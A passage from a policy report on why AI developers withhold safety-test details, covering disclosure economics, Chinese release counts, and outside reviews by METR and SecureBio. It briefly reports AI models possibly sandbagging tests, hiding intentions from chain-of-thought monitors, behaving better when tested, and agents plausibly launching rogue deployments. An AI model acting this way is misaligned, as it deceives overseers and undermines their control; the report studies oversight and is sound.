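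Attackers can reason in the same way. If a company publishes uplift results for three models but omits them for the fourth, an attacker may decide that the fourth is worth trying, so an omission meant to avoid an information hazard can create an attention hazard.

Attackers learn less from a developer's silence about details if the developer has already announced the main result. Anthropic announces when it treats a model as able to help people make known biological weapons, so attackers learn little more from a missing transcript. They can infer more from missing details when a developer publishes neither its thresholds nor its conclusion about whether a model has reached them.

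A developer can avoid sending this signal by deciding before a test which kinds of detail it will publish, and following that list whatever the result. It would always publish the number of questions, the hours worked and the score, and always withhold working protocols, including those from tests the model failed. The drawback is that the developer will sometimes have to publish an embarrassing score or withhold a harmless transcript.

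Deciding early also avoids publicity. Lewis and colleagues warn that late attempts at secrecy can backfire, because a public argument over whether to release something draws attention to it. In 2011, a virologist gave a conference talk on experiments to make bird flu spread between mammals. An American advisory board later recommended against publishing the experiments, and the dispute that followed involved two governments and the World Health Organization.

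*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) warns that an exception for information hazards could become a cover for "selective opacity" unless someone has to justify each use. It proposes that a committee with at least one independent reviewer make each decision. A public log would record what kinds of material were withheld, who approved the decision and when it will be reconsidered. The log would work best if it covered the same kinds of material for every model, because an entry that appeared only after a bad result would reveal that result.

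Such a policy also has to cover tests that the developer never mentions. Reuel and colleagues ask evaluators to explain how they balance transparency against misuse, and how they deal with the "file-drawer" risk that some tests go unreported. A fixed list of details for reported tests will not prevent selective disclosure if a developer can leave out a whole test after seeing its result.

### More openness for inability claims

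The Frontier Model Forum reports that some experts want developers to be more open when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. One reason is that tests of such a model should reveal little that would help an attacker. The other is that outsiders need the details to check the claim, which the developer may be using to justify releasing the model without stronger safeguards.

The first reason applies to the model's answers but not to the test materials. A question that describes part of a weapons program is just as hazardous when the model gets it wrong. A developer's claim that its model lacks a dangerous capability therefore strengthens the case for publishing scores, elicitation details and failed attempts, but not for publishing a full threat model or a private set of questions. Developers also need to check failed attempts before publishing them, because an answer can fail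 overall and still contain a useful step.

If a developer publishes more details when it claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability, its silence about other models could become more revealing. This matters less if the developer announces its verdict on every model, because everyone then knows which models it considers dangerous, whatever details it publishes.

The second reason matters more as models improve. In biology, Anthropic's remaining claim about what its models cannot do concerns novel weapons, where the test materials may be especially sensitive and a wrong conclusion especially harmful.

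## Commercial, legal and strategic reasons for silence

Many of the details missing from test reports would be useless to an attacker, so information hazards cannot explain why developers leave them out. Developers state some of their other reasons, and critics infer the rest from what companies do. Those inferences need more care, because a missing report looks the same whether the company was hiding a bad result, short of time or afraid of a lawsuit.

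### Trade secrets

In their 2024 Seoul commitments, sixteen companies promised to be open about how they assess and manage extreme risks, unless openness would increase the danger or reveal commercial secrets to a degree that the public benefit could not justify. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, points out that this wording requires companies to weigh the harms of disclosure against its benefits, so a company cannot rely on the exception just by showing that a fact is commercially sensitive.

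Belfield looks at what companies could disclose before they train a model, such as the training dates, computing power, data and expected abilities. He accepts that some of this is sensitive. A rival that knew when training would end could guess the release date and rush its own product out first, and it could roughly estimate the developer's costs from the amount of computing power.

Most test results are less sensitive by the time a model report appears, since rivals can buy access to the model and run public benchmarks on it themselves. They can't do this with a helpful-only version, so they may still learn something new from its scores. Developers can also have good reason to keep elicitation methods private, since software that helps a model find security flaws in a test might also help paying customers write better code. But it is hard to see what a rival would gain from knowing the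 number of attempts, the graders' qualifications or the score that would have caused concern.

The Seoul exception also applies only to public disclosure. The companies agreed that they should still share the more detailed information with trusted actors, including their home governments, as appropriate. Belfield adds that competition law should not prevent companies from informing the public or a government. The legal concern is that competitors might privately share sensitive information with each other.

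### Private tests and training data

AI companies train their models on huge amounts of text, much of it from the internet. If a test's questions and answers end up in that text, a later model can score well by remembering them. This is called contamination, and OpenAI suspected it when GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on a test of known software flaws. Evaluators openly cite contamination as a reason for secrecy, and under the Canadian institute's guidance, they should hold back some questions to guard against it.

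Contamination, where test questions end up in a model's training data, usually makes the model look more dangerous than it is, so an honest developer has as much interest in preventing it as its critics do. A dishonest developer could train its model to fail published questions, making it look safer than it is. Either possibility is a good reason to keep most of the questions private.

Neither reason justifies keeping anything else about the test private. The developer can even publish a sample question without contaminating the test, by writing an extra one that it never scores. Once the test is saturated and no longer in use, the developer can publish all the harmless questions.

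### Release schedules

In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published safety results, according to Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI*. Critics often suspect that companies rush out models before they have finished writing about the tests. The delay fits that explanation, but it would also fit a slow internal review or a decision to wait until journalists had lost interest. When Google called the model card "forthcoming", it acknowledged the delay without explaining it.

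A careful report takes time, because someone has to check it for hazardous details and the final version of the model can't be tested until it is finished. Belfield answers the general complaint about paperwork by arguing that companies plan the long, expensive training of a frontier model in detail, so they already hold most of the information, and writing it up takes little work by comparison. He was discussing facts known before training, and his argument is less convincing for results that arrive a few days before launch.

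A company that runs out of time can still publish a page on release day listing the tests it has finished, the tests still running and the date of the full report. It also chooses its own release date. A tight schedule is therefore a fair explanation for a short report but a weaker one for publishing no report that day, and it does not explain why a report never appears.

Belfield suggests that before training begins, a company could state which internal teams and outside bodies will test the model, what resources they will have and how many weeks they will get. Outsiders could then compare the plan with what happened and see whether testing had been rushed, for example if the company had planned eight weeks of outside testing but the evaluators got one.

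### Legal exposure

The legal reason is mostly an inference. It is hard to prove that a company broke a vague promise, but if it breaks an exact one, a customer, investor or regulator could argue that the promise misled them. This risk is probably growing for Anthropic, which has filed to sell shares to the public and will have many more investors who might sue.

Fear of lawsuits could explain some of the vague wording in safety frameworks. Anthropic, at least, gives scientific reasons for its looser wording, but this is weak evidence against the legal explanation, since a company worried about lawsuits would have no reason to say so. Stronger evidence is that Anthropic still makes some exact promises, such as publishing an analysis within 30 days in certain cases, and that it volunteered in 2024 that it had finished a round of testing three days late.

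Fear of breaking a promise also applies only to statements about the future, so it gives a company no reason to hide how many hours its testers worked last month. For completed tests, a company might worry that a report could become evidence against it. If a report recorded a tester's warning about a weakness, and someone later exploited that weakness in an attack, the victims could use the report to argue that the company knew. Belfield notes that companies call their training datasets commercially sensitive, while critics allege that openness might also reveal copyrighted material and help people who want to sue. That allegation is about data, so it is only weak evidence of why a company would hide test results. A detailed report can also help a company in court by showing that it took reasonable care.

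### Why silence should unravel

Critics also suspect that developers stay silent to avoid publishing bad news. One missing detail can't prove this, but economists have worked out when silence should be read as bad news.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller with a closed box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and cannot lie, but may say nothing or something vague. If the seller says there are at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven could have said "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer concludes that a seller who says nothing has an empty box. Because buyers will reason this way, the seller does best by giving the true number.

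The same thing happens with test results. Suppose each developer knows how safe its model is on a scale from 0 to 100, that models are spread evenly along the scale, and that readers want the safest one. If every developer stayed silent, readers would assume the average, 50. Developers with scores above 50 would then publish to show that their models are safer than readers assume. The average among the silent would fall to 25, so everyone above 25 would publish, and the average would fall again, to 12.5. This continues until only a developer with a score of 0 has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this unravelling.

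Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached a similar result for a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but cannot misstate them. If communication is free and the buyer can detect that something is missing, the buyer does best to be extremely skeptical, and the salesman then does best to disclose everything. In another version of the model, the salesman reports the favorable facts and withholds the rest.

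Grossman deliberately considered a seller who would never deal with the same customers again, because that seller has the strongest incentive to hide bad quality. AI developers want repeat customers, so they should be under even more pressure to disclose, but they leave out details they could publish with almost no effort or expense. At least one of the argument's assumptions must therefore be false in their case.

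### When disclosure has a cost

In 1983 the accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia dropped the assumption that disclosure is free. Zhu (2015), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, explains that the cost in Verrecchia's theory comes from revealing information that others, such as competitors, could use against the company. The cost is the same whether the news is good or bad. Companies disclose only news good enough to be worth the cost, so investors who hear nothing can't tell whether the news was bad or just not good enough to disclose.

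Verrecchia used bell-shaped distributions, but the arithmetic is simpler with safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. Suppose that publishing a score harms a developer as much as losing *c* points would, and that developers with scores below some cut-off *t* stay silent. Readers then assume that a silent developer has the average score of that group, *t*/2. A developer exactly at the cut-off must do equally well either way:

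*t* − *c* = *t*/2, so *t* = 2*c*

| Cost of disclosure | Who stays silent | What readers assume about them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only a developer with a score of 0 | 0 |
| 10 | Those below 20 | 10 |
| 40 | Those below 80 | 40 |
| 50 or more | Everyone | 50 |

If publishing takes 40 points from a developer with a score of 75, it is left with 35. Readers would credit it with 40 if it said nothing, so it stays silent even though its model is among the safer ones. If publishing took only 10 points, it would publish, and readers would be right to suspect any developer that did not.

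If disclosure really does expose trade secrets, take staff time and create legal risk, readers should not assume the worst about a silent developer. A developer with something to hide therefore benefits when readers believe that disclosure is burdensome. But the burden varies from one detail to another. Publishing the code of a valuable scaffold might be among the most burdensome disclosures, while publishing the number of test questions is among the least, so silence about that number is hard to excuse.

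### When nobody knows whether there was a test

Companies may stay silent even when disclosure has no direct cost. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without affecting future earnings. He argued that investors do not know whether a manager has the information, so they cannot tell a silent manager with bad news from one with no news.

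For example, suppose there are 100 AI models and their developers never tested 25 of them. Readers know how many models were untested but not which ones, and they assume that those models would score 50 on average. The scores of the other 75 are spread evenly from 0 to 100. If the developers of the worst-scoring third of those 75 stay silent, readers see 50 models without results. Half of these are untested and the other half have an average score of about 17, so readers expect an average of about 33 across the 50. Any developer with a score below 33 is therefore better off staying silent, even if publishing is free. If half of the 100 models were untested, the cut-off would rise to about 41.

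This assumes that readers do not hold the lack of a test against a company. A manager may have no forecast, but an AI developer chooses whether to test. If readers suspected developers of skipping tests when they expected bad results, they would give untested models less credit, and fewer developers could pass off bad results as missing tests. A developer can also show whether it ran a test, without publishing any score, by listing every test it ran.

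Unravelling can fail for other reasons too. Readers usually can't check a score on a private test the way they can count apples in a box. They may also disagree about what counts as good news. A low score on a biology test reassures a regulator but might put off a pharmaceutical company, so if the developer withholds the score, neither can be sure what it was trying to hide. And many customers never think about the danger. Someone who wants help with emails may not know that biological tests exist, so they won't notice that the results are missing. Li, Peitz and Zhao (2014), in *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness*, found in a theoretical model of a monopoly that disclosure becomes less likely as the share of customers unaware of a product's possible harms rises.

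### Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1

None of these economists was writing about AI developers. This report applies their arguments to two releases from 2025 and then to a count of Chinese models.

For weeks, Transformer noted, it was unclear whether Google had done any safety testing on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is the kind of uncertainty Dye's explanation relies on. A reader who followed Grossman strictly would still have assumed the worst while the safety results were missing. On Google's account, that reader would have been wrong, because the report eventually reached a fairly reassuring conclusion on biology.

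Zhu lists two possible reasons for companies to report their accounts late. Disclosure may harm a company less as time passes, because rivals get less use out of the information, or managers may hold back bad news in the hope that good news will arrive to offset it. The first reason fits the delayed Gemini 2.5 Pro report somewhat better, because the news in it was not obviously bad. But the report contained too little about biology to settle the question, and a shortage of time would explain the delay just as well.

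OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in 2025 and never published a system card for it, so a delay in writing can't explain the omission. OpenAI may have thought that the model was not advanced enough to need one. It had told the Biden White House that it would "publish reports for all new significant model public releases", wording that let the company decide for itself which models were significant. Google could also point to the wording of the commitment, which some people argue did not require a report on the day of release.

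If GPT-4.1 added no new danger, OpenAI could have reassured readers with little effort by publishing a one-page statement with a few scores. It released the model without a system card, which suggests that it expected little penalty for silence. The missing card is therefore better evidence of what readers tolerate than of how dangerous the model was.

### The count of Chinese releases

In October 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis published a count of safety disclosures by nine leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek. The Indian Express reported that the count covered 857 models released between 2021 and September 15, 2026.

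| Finding | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety result for that specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Result available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

Another 13 releases fit neither the first row nor the last, presumably because the companies made only general statements about them. SemiAnalysis required a specific result on a subject such as harmful answers, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities, not just a claim that a company had evaluated a model or trained it to be safe.

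The counting rules make the percentages look worse than a count of major launches would. Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains that the 857 releases include 116 research models, and that SemiAnalysis did not count a main model's result for its other sizes and versions. A company that released one model in eight sizes and published results only for the largest would get credit for one release out of eight. Companies also divide their models into versions differently, so SemiAnalysis warned against using the percentages to rank companies by safety. It gave no comparable figures for American developers.

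It found that, however one counts versions, no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering all three dangers it looked for: cyberattacks, biology and loss of control.

SemiAnalysis cautioned that a missing result does not prove that no test was run. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* gives a reason to take that warning seriously. CAICT, a Chinese research institute, has tested Chinese models and found high risks, but it anonymizes most of the results it reports, so readers can't tell which models did badly. By Grossman's reasoning, companies whose models did well should now want to identify themselves. If they don't, they either see some disadvantage in doing so or doubt that anyone would reward them.

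Fear of bad news is an especially poor explanation for silence about weak models. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* argues that DeepSeek's V3.2 is probably not capable enough to be dangerous, but that this is no reason to skip safety testing, because nobody can take back a model once its weights are public. If that estimate is right, DeepSeek could have published low scores on dangerous-capability tests without risking its reputation for safety. A company that stays silent in that position probably expects nobody to care, does not want to advertise its model's weaknesses, or has no scores to publish.

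Chinese law gives developers little reason to behave differently. According to SemiAnalysis, the binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users, and do not require developers to assess a frontier model's capabilities or publish the assessment. Pressure would have to come from customers instead, and judging by the count, they have not applied it. The count cannot show how many of the 813 silent releases were dangerous or how many were untested.

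### Why publish a general policy at all

Some companies that publish few results still publicly describe their safety practices. DeepSeek has a general document that describes safety evaluations, adversarial testing and internal systems for managing risk, according to Arab 48. But in December 2025, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud all still lacked a public safety framework, according to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*. American developers publish much longer policies, but many of the promises in them are also too vague to break.

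Grossman's paper gives an example of a claim that nobody can check. A doctor could spend years teaching a patient enough medicine to judge the doctor's research, or could just say "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world". Saying this takes no effort, and nobody can check it because it does not specify what "best" means. The buyers in Grossman's model would treat a claim without a guarantee as if the seller had said nothing. Real readers are less strict, so a developer that promises rigorous testing in its policy may reassure customers, journalists and legislators without revealing scores to rivals or giving lawyers a deadline to enforce.

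A careless company can publish a general policy almost as easily as a careful one, since both can write that they take biological risks seriously. An exact promise distinguishes them better, because a company that does not plan to test its models would expect to be caught breaking it. A general policy therefore shows that a company wants to be seen as careful, which is weak evidence that it is.

Grossman also says that when quality is too hard to describe or check, a seller can offer a warranty against something buyers will notice, such as a car breaking down. The warranty is a sign of quality because a bad car is more expensive to guarantee. Anthropic's rewards for outsiders who get past its biological filters work a little like this, since weak filters would cost the company more money. The comparison is imperfect because the cost also depends on how many skilled people try, and no payment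 could make up for a successful biological attack. A reward can therefore support a claim about the filters but not replace the evidence for it.

A more charitable explanation for a general policy is that the company has never run an uplift trial and may not know what limit to set. In that case, an honest but vague promise is better than an invented number. Publishing early also lets critics suggest improvements. Stelling and colleagues could do so only because the companies had published their frameworks. People can also see when a company weakens a published policy, as several have done.

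Later versions of a policy show which reading fits better. If a vague policy was a first step, the company should replace some of its adjectives with numbers and dates as it gains experience. Anthropic did this with the schedule for its risk reports, even as it loosened its promise to pause. A new developer could make the charitable reading much more credible if its first policy named the promises it considers too vague and the date by which it expects to make them exact.

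## Redaction, attestation and outside review

Readers of a public report can't tell whether a missing detail was hazardous, commercially valuable or just embarrassing, but an outside reviewer who has read the full version can help them judge. How much the public learns depends on what the reviewer saw and checked, and on what the developer let them publish.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025) uses the term "third-party assessments" for outside work that confirms a developer's claims, adds independent methods or supplements the developer's own expertise. Readers need to know which kind of work the outsider did, because a firm that supplies virologists for a test may not check the developer's conclusions.

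| Arrangement | What the outsider does | What readers can infer | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked redaction | Nothing, because the developer marks its own cuts | Something is missing at that point | The missing text could undermine the claim |
| Attestation | Reads the withheld text and describes it in general terms | The text exists, and it does or does not affect the conclusion | The text could be false |
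| Review of the developer's case | Judges whether the evidence supports the conclusion | A qualified critic accepts or rejects the argument | The evidence could be mistaken or selective |
| Independent testing | Runs its own tests on the model | The result does not depend on the developer's testers | The testers may have had too little time or the wrong version |
| Audit | Chooses what to examine and checks claims against company records | The company did what it claims, in the areas the auditor examined | The company may have hidden something |

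Google DeepMind left the alert threshold out of its Gemini 3 Pro report. If the company had printed the sentence with the threshold blacked out, readers would have learned only that it had recorded one. An outsider could have attested that the model scored below the threshold. A reviewer could have judged whether the threshold was sensible, and an independent tester could have rerun the test. An auditor could have searched dated records to find out whether Google DeepMind had set the threshold before the test, and whether it had run other tests it never reported.

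### METR's first review of a risk report

Anthropic (2025) wrote a pilot risk report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. The company concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. It removed some passages from the public version because they would directly increase the risk of misuse or would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. METR and an internal team that stress-tests the company's safety arguments read the full text.

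Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) answers four questions about them:

- What did Anthropic remove? The redactions were fairly small. They covered how the company trains its models and filters their training data, how its models differ across generations, and the state of its internal research. Anthropic had marked every one at the place where it cut the text.
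- Do the public reasons apply? METR agreed that every passage fell under misuse or commercial sensitivity, and thought that publishing the passages would plausibly benefit competitors.
- Did Anthropic strike a reasonable balance between its own interests and the public's? METR thought so, because publishing the passages would have done little for transparency or safety, or even some harm.
- Are any of the redactions material, meaning that they affect METR's view of the claims? METR identified two. One was an estimate of how much more computing effort had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, and the other was a set of details about how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4.

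The answer about materiality is the most useful to readers because it shows where they have to take METR's word. Anthropic used the computing estimate to argue that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. METR could attest that the estimate existed and supported the argument, but it could not directly verify that the estimate was right.

METR also gave Anthropic an assurance checklist, a set of assumptions that the company had to confirm or deny with a brief explanation. One was that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would silently weaken a capability relevant to its thresholds. Another was that nobody had seen the model deliberately do badly on tests at any point in training. METR published the assumptions but could not publish the answers, so readers mostly don't know how Anthropic replied.

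METR tried to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers, and METR could also contact other employees privately. METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview is a weak check on those answers.

By then the checklist had led to the discovery of an error. One item concerned the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Monitors read this text for signs of bad intentions, but if training penalizes a model for writing them down, the model may learn to hide them. Anthropic first answered that it had put negligible pressure of this kind on its models. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its risk report. An outsider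 who had only read the report and commented on the redactions would probably have missed this.

METR agreed that the risk was low, though it thought Anthropic was overconfident about some of its evidence. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. Anthropic addressed many of them in its revisions, and the published review listed 3 significant and 9 minor issues. Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic checked the review before publication and made no changes.

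### Agreement that rests on later evidence

METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 and again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis. It was most concerned that the model might behave better when it recognized a test. METR also noted some minor misbehavior that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

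METR was harsher in May about Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which had argued that the company's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found that the evidence did not adequately support this claim. Some of the evidence came from a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that AI could make research substantially and dangerously faster long before automating it completely. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a key field.

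METR agreed with Anthropic in both reviews, but the most important finding is that it relied partly on what had happened since the model's release, which Anthropic could not have known when it decided to release the model. To judge whether a developer's decision was justified, readers need the reviewer's opinion of the developer's evidence as well as of the final risk level.

For both reports, METR published separate reviews of the original and revised versions, and recommended that readers use the review of the original. If reviewers published only their assessment of the corrected text, the public would not learn how many mistakes the developer had made without help.

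### Four companies at once

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it very hard to shut down.

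The companies saw a draft of the public report a week before publication but had no right to approve it. METR made small corrections in response to their comments. The companies controlled which of their private information METR could disclose, and METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

METR acknowledged making compromises. Any company could withdraw without the public finding out, until it approved the use of its information. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. It explained that it depends on good working relationships with them.

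The most serious of these weaknesses is that a company could withdraw without the public knowing. If a reviewer found serious problems at three of ten companies and those three withdrew, the public would read an accurate report on the seven companies without serious problems. METR could have fixed this by naming the participants at the start, although some companies might then have refused to take part.

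### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic published its next risk report on August 14, 2026, covering the period up to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). It came out without a published outside review. Mowshowitz noted in thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, could have requested one but had not. The report did include a section in which Claude reviewed the company's assessment of misalignment, but this was not an outside review because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

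METR later reviewed two sections. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". The review appeared on October 20, 67 days after the report. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (thezvi), Mowshowitz summarized METR as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk was low.

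The second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on much more evidence and was part of a longer investigation of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR agreed that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR was free to publish this disagreement about a safety decision. But the review came out on November 5, nearly three months after the report, when the next risk report could have been almost due.

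The investigation behind that review shows how an outside reviewer's access can grow faster than the public's. METR's staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29 and concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's account, METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative. METR published a table of the main evidence, showing what it could and could not discuss, and admitted that the public had to rely on METR's judgment far more than was ideal.

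Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted this criticism. "We redacted a lot," he wrote in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details behind the speedup were commercially sensitive and could also give rivals a "roadmap" for going faster, which would make the risks worse.

The redacted passages are a plausible information hazard, but they would also be valuable to competitors, so readers can't tell which reason mattered more. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz regretted that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, the obstacles that might slow AI research down. Outsiders who want to argue that progress will soon slow have little published evidence to work with. Readers had to trust METR about much of the case in November 2026,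 compared with two details in 2025.

### The gap in biology and cybersecurity

METR's reviews of risk reports cover misaligned models and automated research. Nobody appears to have published a comparable review of a developer's withheld evidence about biological weapons or cyberattacks. METR lists no review of the August report's biological section among its publications up to November 5.

Outsiders such as SecureBio and AISI test models for these dangers, but a tester can measure what a model does without seeing how the developer reached its conclusion. Anthropic's outside testing partners saw its complete biological assessment of Opus 4. The public would have learned much more if one of them had described what the public version left out and whether the omissions mattered.

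In cybersecurity, the nearest equivalents are reviews of incidents. METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and Anthropic agreed to work with METR on an independent review of the three break-ins during its own tests. Members of Congress asked in a follow-up letter, published by Rep. Casar's office, whether Anthropic would publish METR's findings in full, and by what date. Such a review can establish what went wrong in a test, but it would not settle whether a developer has assigned a model the right level of cyber ability.

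METR's four questions would work just as well for a biological report. An outside reviewer of an imaginary developer could write:

> We compared the full biological section with the public version. The developer marked all nine of its redactions. Eight remove the names of pathogens or steps in an attack, and we agree that publishing them could help an attacker. The ninth removes the score that would have put the model over the threshold. We see no security reason to withhold it, and we could not have agreed with the developer's conclusion without it.

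### SecureBio's rules

Evaluators have begun to write down the conditions under which they will work. Several belong to the AI Evaluator Forum, whose AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, has published the rules it follows to meet the standard, along with some additional ones.

SecureBio asks developers for two versions of a model, one as close as possible to the planned release and one without safety filters or safety training. It promises to disclose which versions it used for each test, and to state publicly if its access was too limited to judge some aspect of the model. If it had disclosed the versions in its summary on GPT-5.6 Sol, readers would know whether OpenAI's filters were on during the safeguard tests.

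SecureBio asks companies to pay the costs of some assessments and takes no money for others. In each public report, it discloses which arrangement applied, and it never accepts funding that depends on the result. It also chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and the writing.

SecureBio's rules on redaction are stricter than the terms METR has accepted. SecureBio withholds material that is hazardous or is protected intellectual property. To decide what is hazardous, it uses an existing list of material that models should refuse to provide, or consults specialists in universities, civil society and government. Developers see the report in advance and can point out confidential business information, but they have "no authority to redact our results to conceal performance or unfavorable findings". When SecureBio redacts something, it says whether the redaction materially affects its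 conclusions.

A developer could still argue that an embarrassing result is also a business secret. For instance, a filter's poor test score might reveal how the filter works. The rules don't remove that conflict, but readers would at least know from the statement about materiality that they were missing something important.

SecureBio also protects its tests from the companies whose models it evaluates. It keeps some tasks entirely private and compares each model's scores on the private and shared tasks. A model that does much better on the shared tasks may have been trained on them. Companies get only summary statistics, so they can't train a model to improve on particular questions.

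These rules are useful partly because such details are often missing. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most of the evaluation reports it examined omitted the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest, and the level and type of access they had to the model.

### Four levels of assurance

Two outside assessments can both be honest and still deserve very different amounts of trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this difference. Some of its authors work for evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, that would get more work if auditing spread.

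| Level | Duration | Main access | What the auditor could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with filters on or off, and a little internal information | Differences between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internal workings, training and computing records, decision records, and interviews across departments | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
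| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data, relevant staff and safety communications, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

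Brundage and colleagues stress that the cost estimates are very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. When they wrote in January 2026, auditors could already carry out AAL-1 audits, while AAL-3 looked very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible.

The levels differ most in how much the auditor takes on trust. At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor would also repeat some of the company's own tests and check its records to see whether it followed its release procedure. Audits at either level can reveal mistakes but are not good at detecting deliberate deception by the company.

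METR's work does not fit neatly into one level. For the October review of the misalignment section, it read a single document and ran no tests. The investigation it finished nine days later came much closer to AAL-2. That investigation took about 11 weeks of work and drew on internal data and staff interviews, but it covered only one question.

Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should examine whole companies, because a correct finding about one product can mislead people about the rest. For example, an auditor who tested only the public version of Claude could have found Anthropic's biological filters working well without learning that contractor traffic had bypassed them.

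### Who controls the review

The company usually chooses its reviewer, so it can avoid critics it considers unfair or too thorough. To stop companies from choosing lenient auditors, Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms, waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and an independent body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also want auditors to draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason.

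Outside evaluators can have conflicts of interest even when developers do not pay them. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments. METR does accept free access to models, which it needs for much of its research. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so no single developer's money seems essential to it, but a developer's cooperation is harder to replace. SecureBio sometimes takes payment but does not let developers hide bad results, so a reader who looked only at funding could misjudge which of the two is more independent.

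Finding no problems is less informative when testers had little time to look. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, while some other assessments have lasted more than 20 working days. Suppose a model has a serious flaw that testers have a 5 percent chance of finding on any given day. They would have a 23 percent chance of finding it within 5 days (1 − 0.95⁵) and a 64 percent chance within 20. The real daily chance is unknown, but readers can't adjust for testing time even roughly if a report omits the number of days.

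Companies have a fair reason to limit access, since information could leak through every outsider who has it. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, which gave access only to public models, and had later probed its public-facing systems. It believed they had reached no sensitive information. Reviewers can reduce the risk by reading documents on the company's premises or on its devices.

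The power to stop publication is the hardest problem to see from outside. METR's terms have varied considerably:

| METR publication | What METR worked from | What the company could block |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | The unredacted report, internal evidence, written answers and one interview to check them | METR describes a review before publication, meant to prevent leaks |
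| Four companies, May 2026 | Internal models and private information | Disclosure of its own private information, or its whole participation by leaving early |
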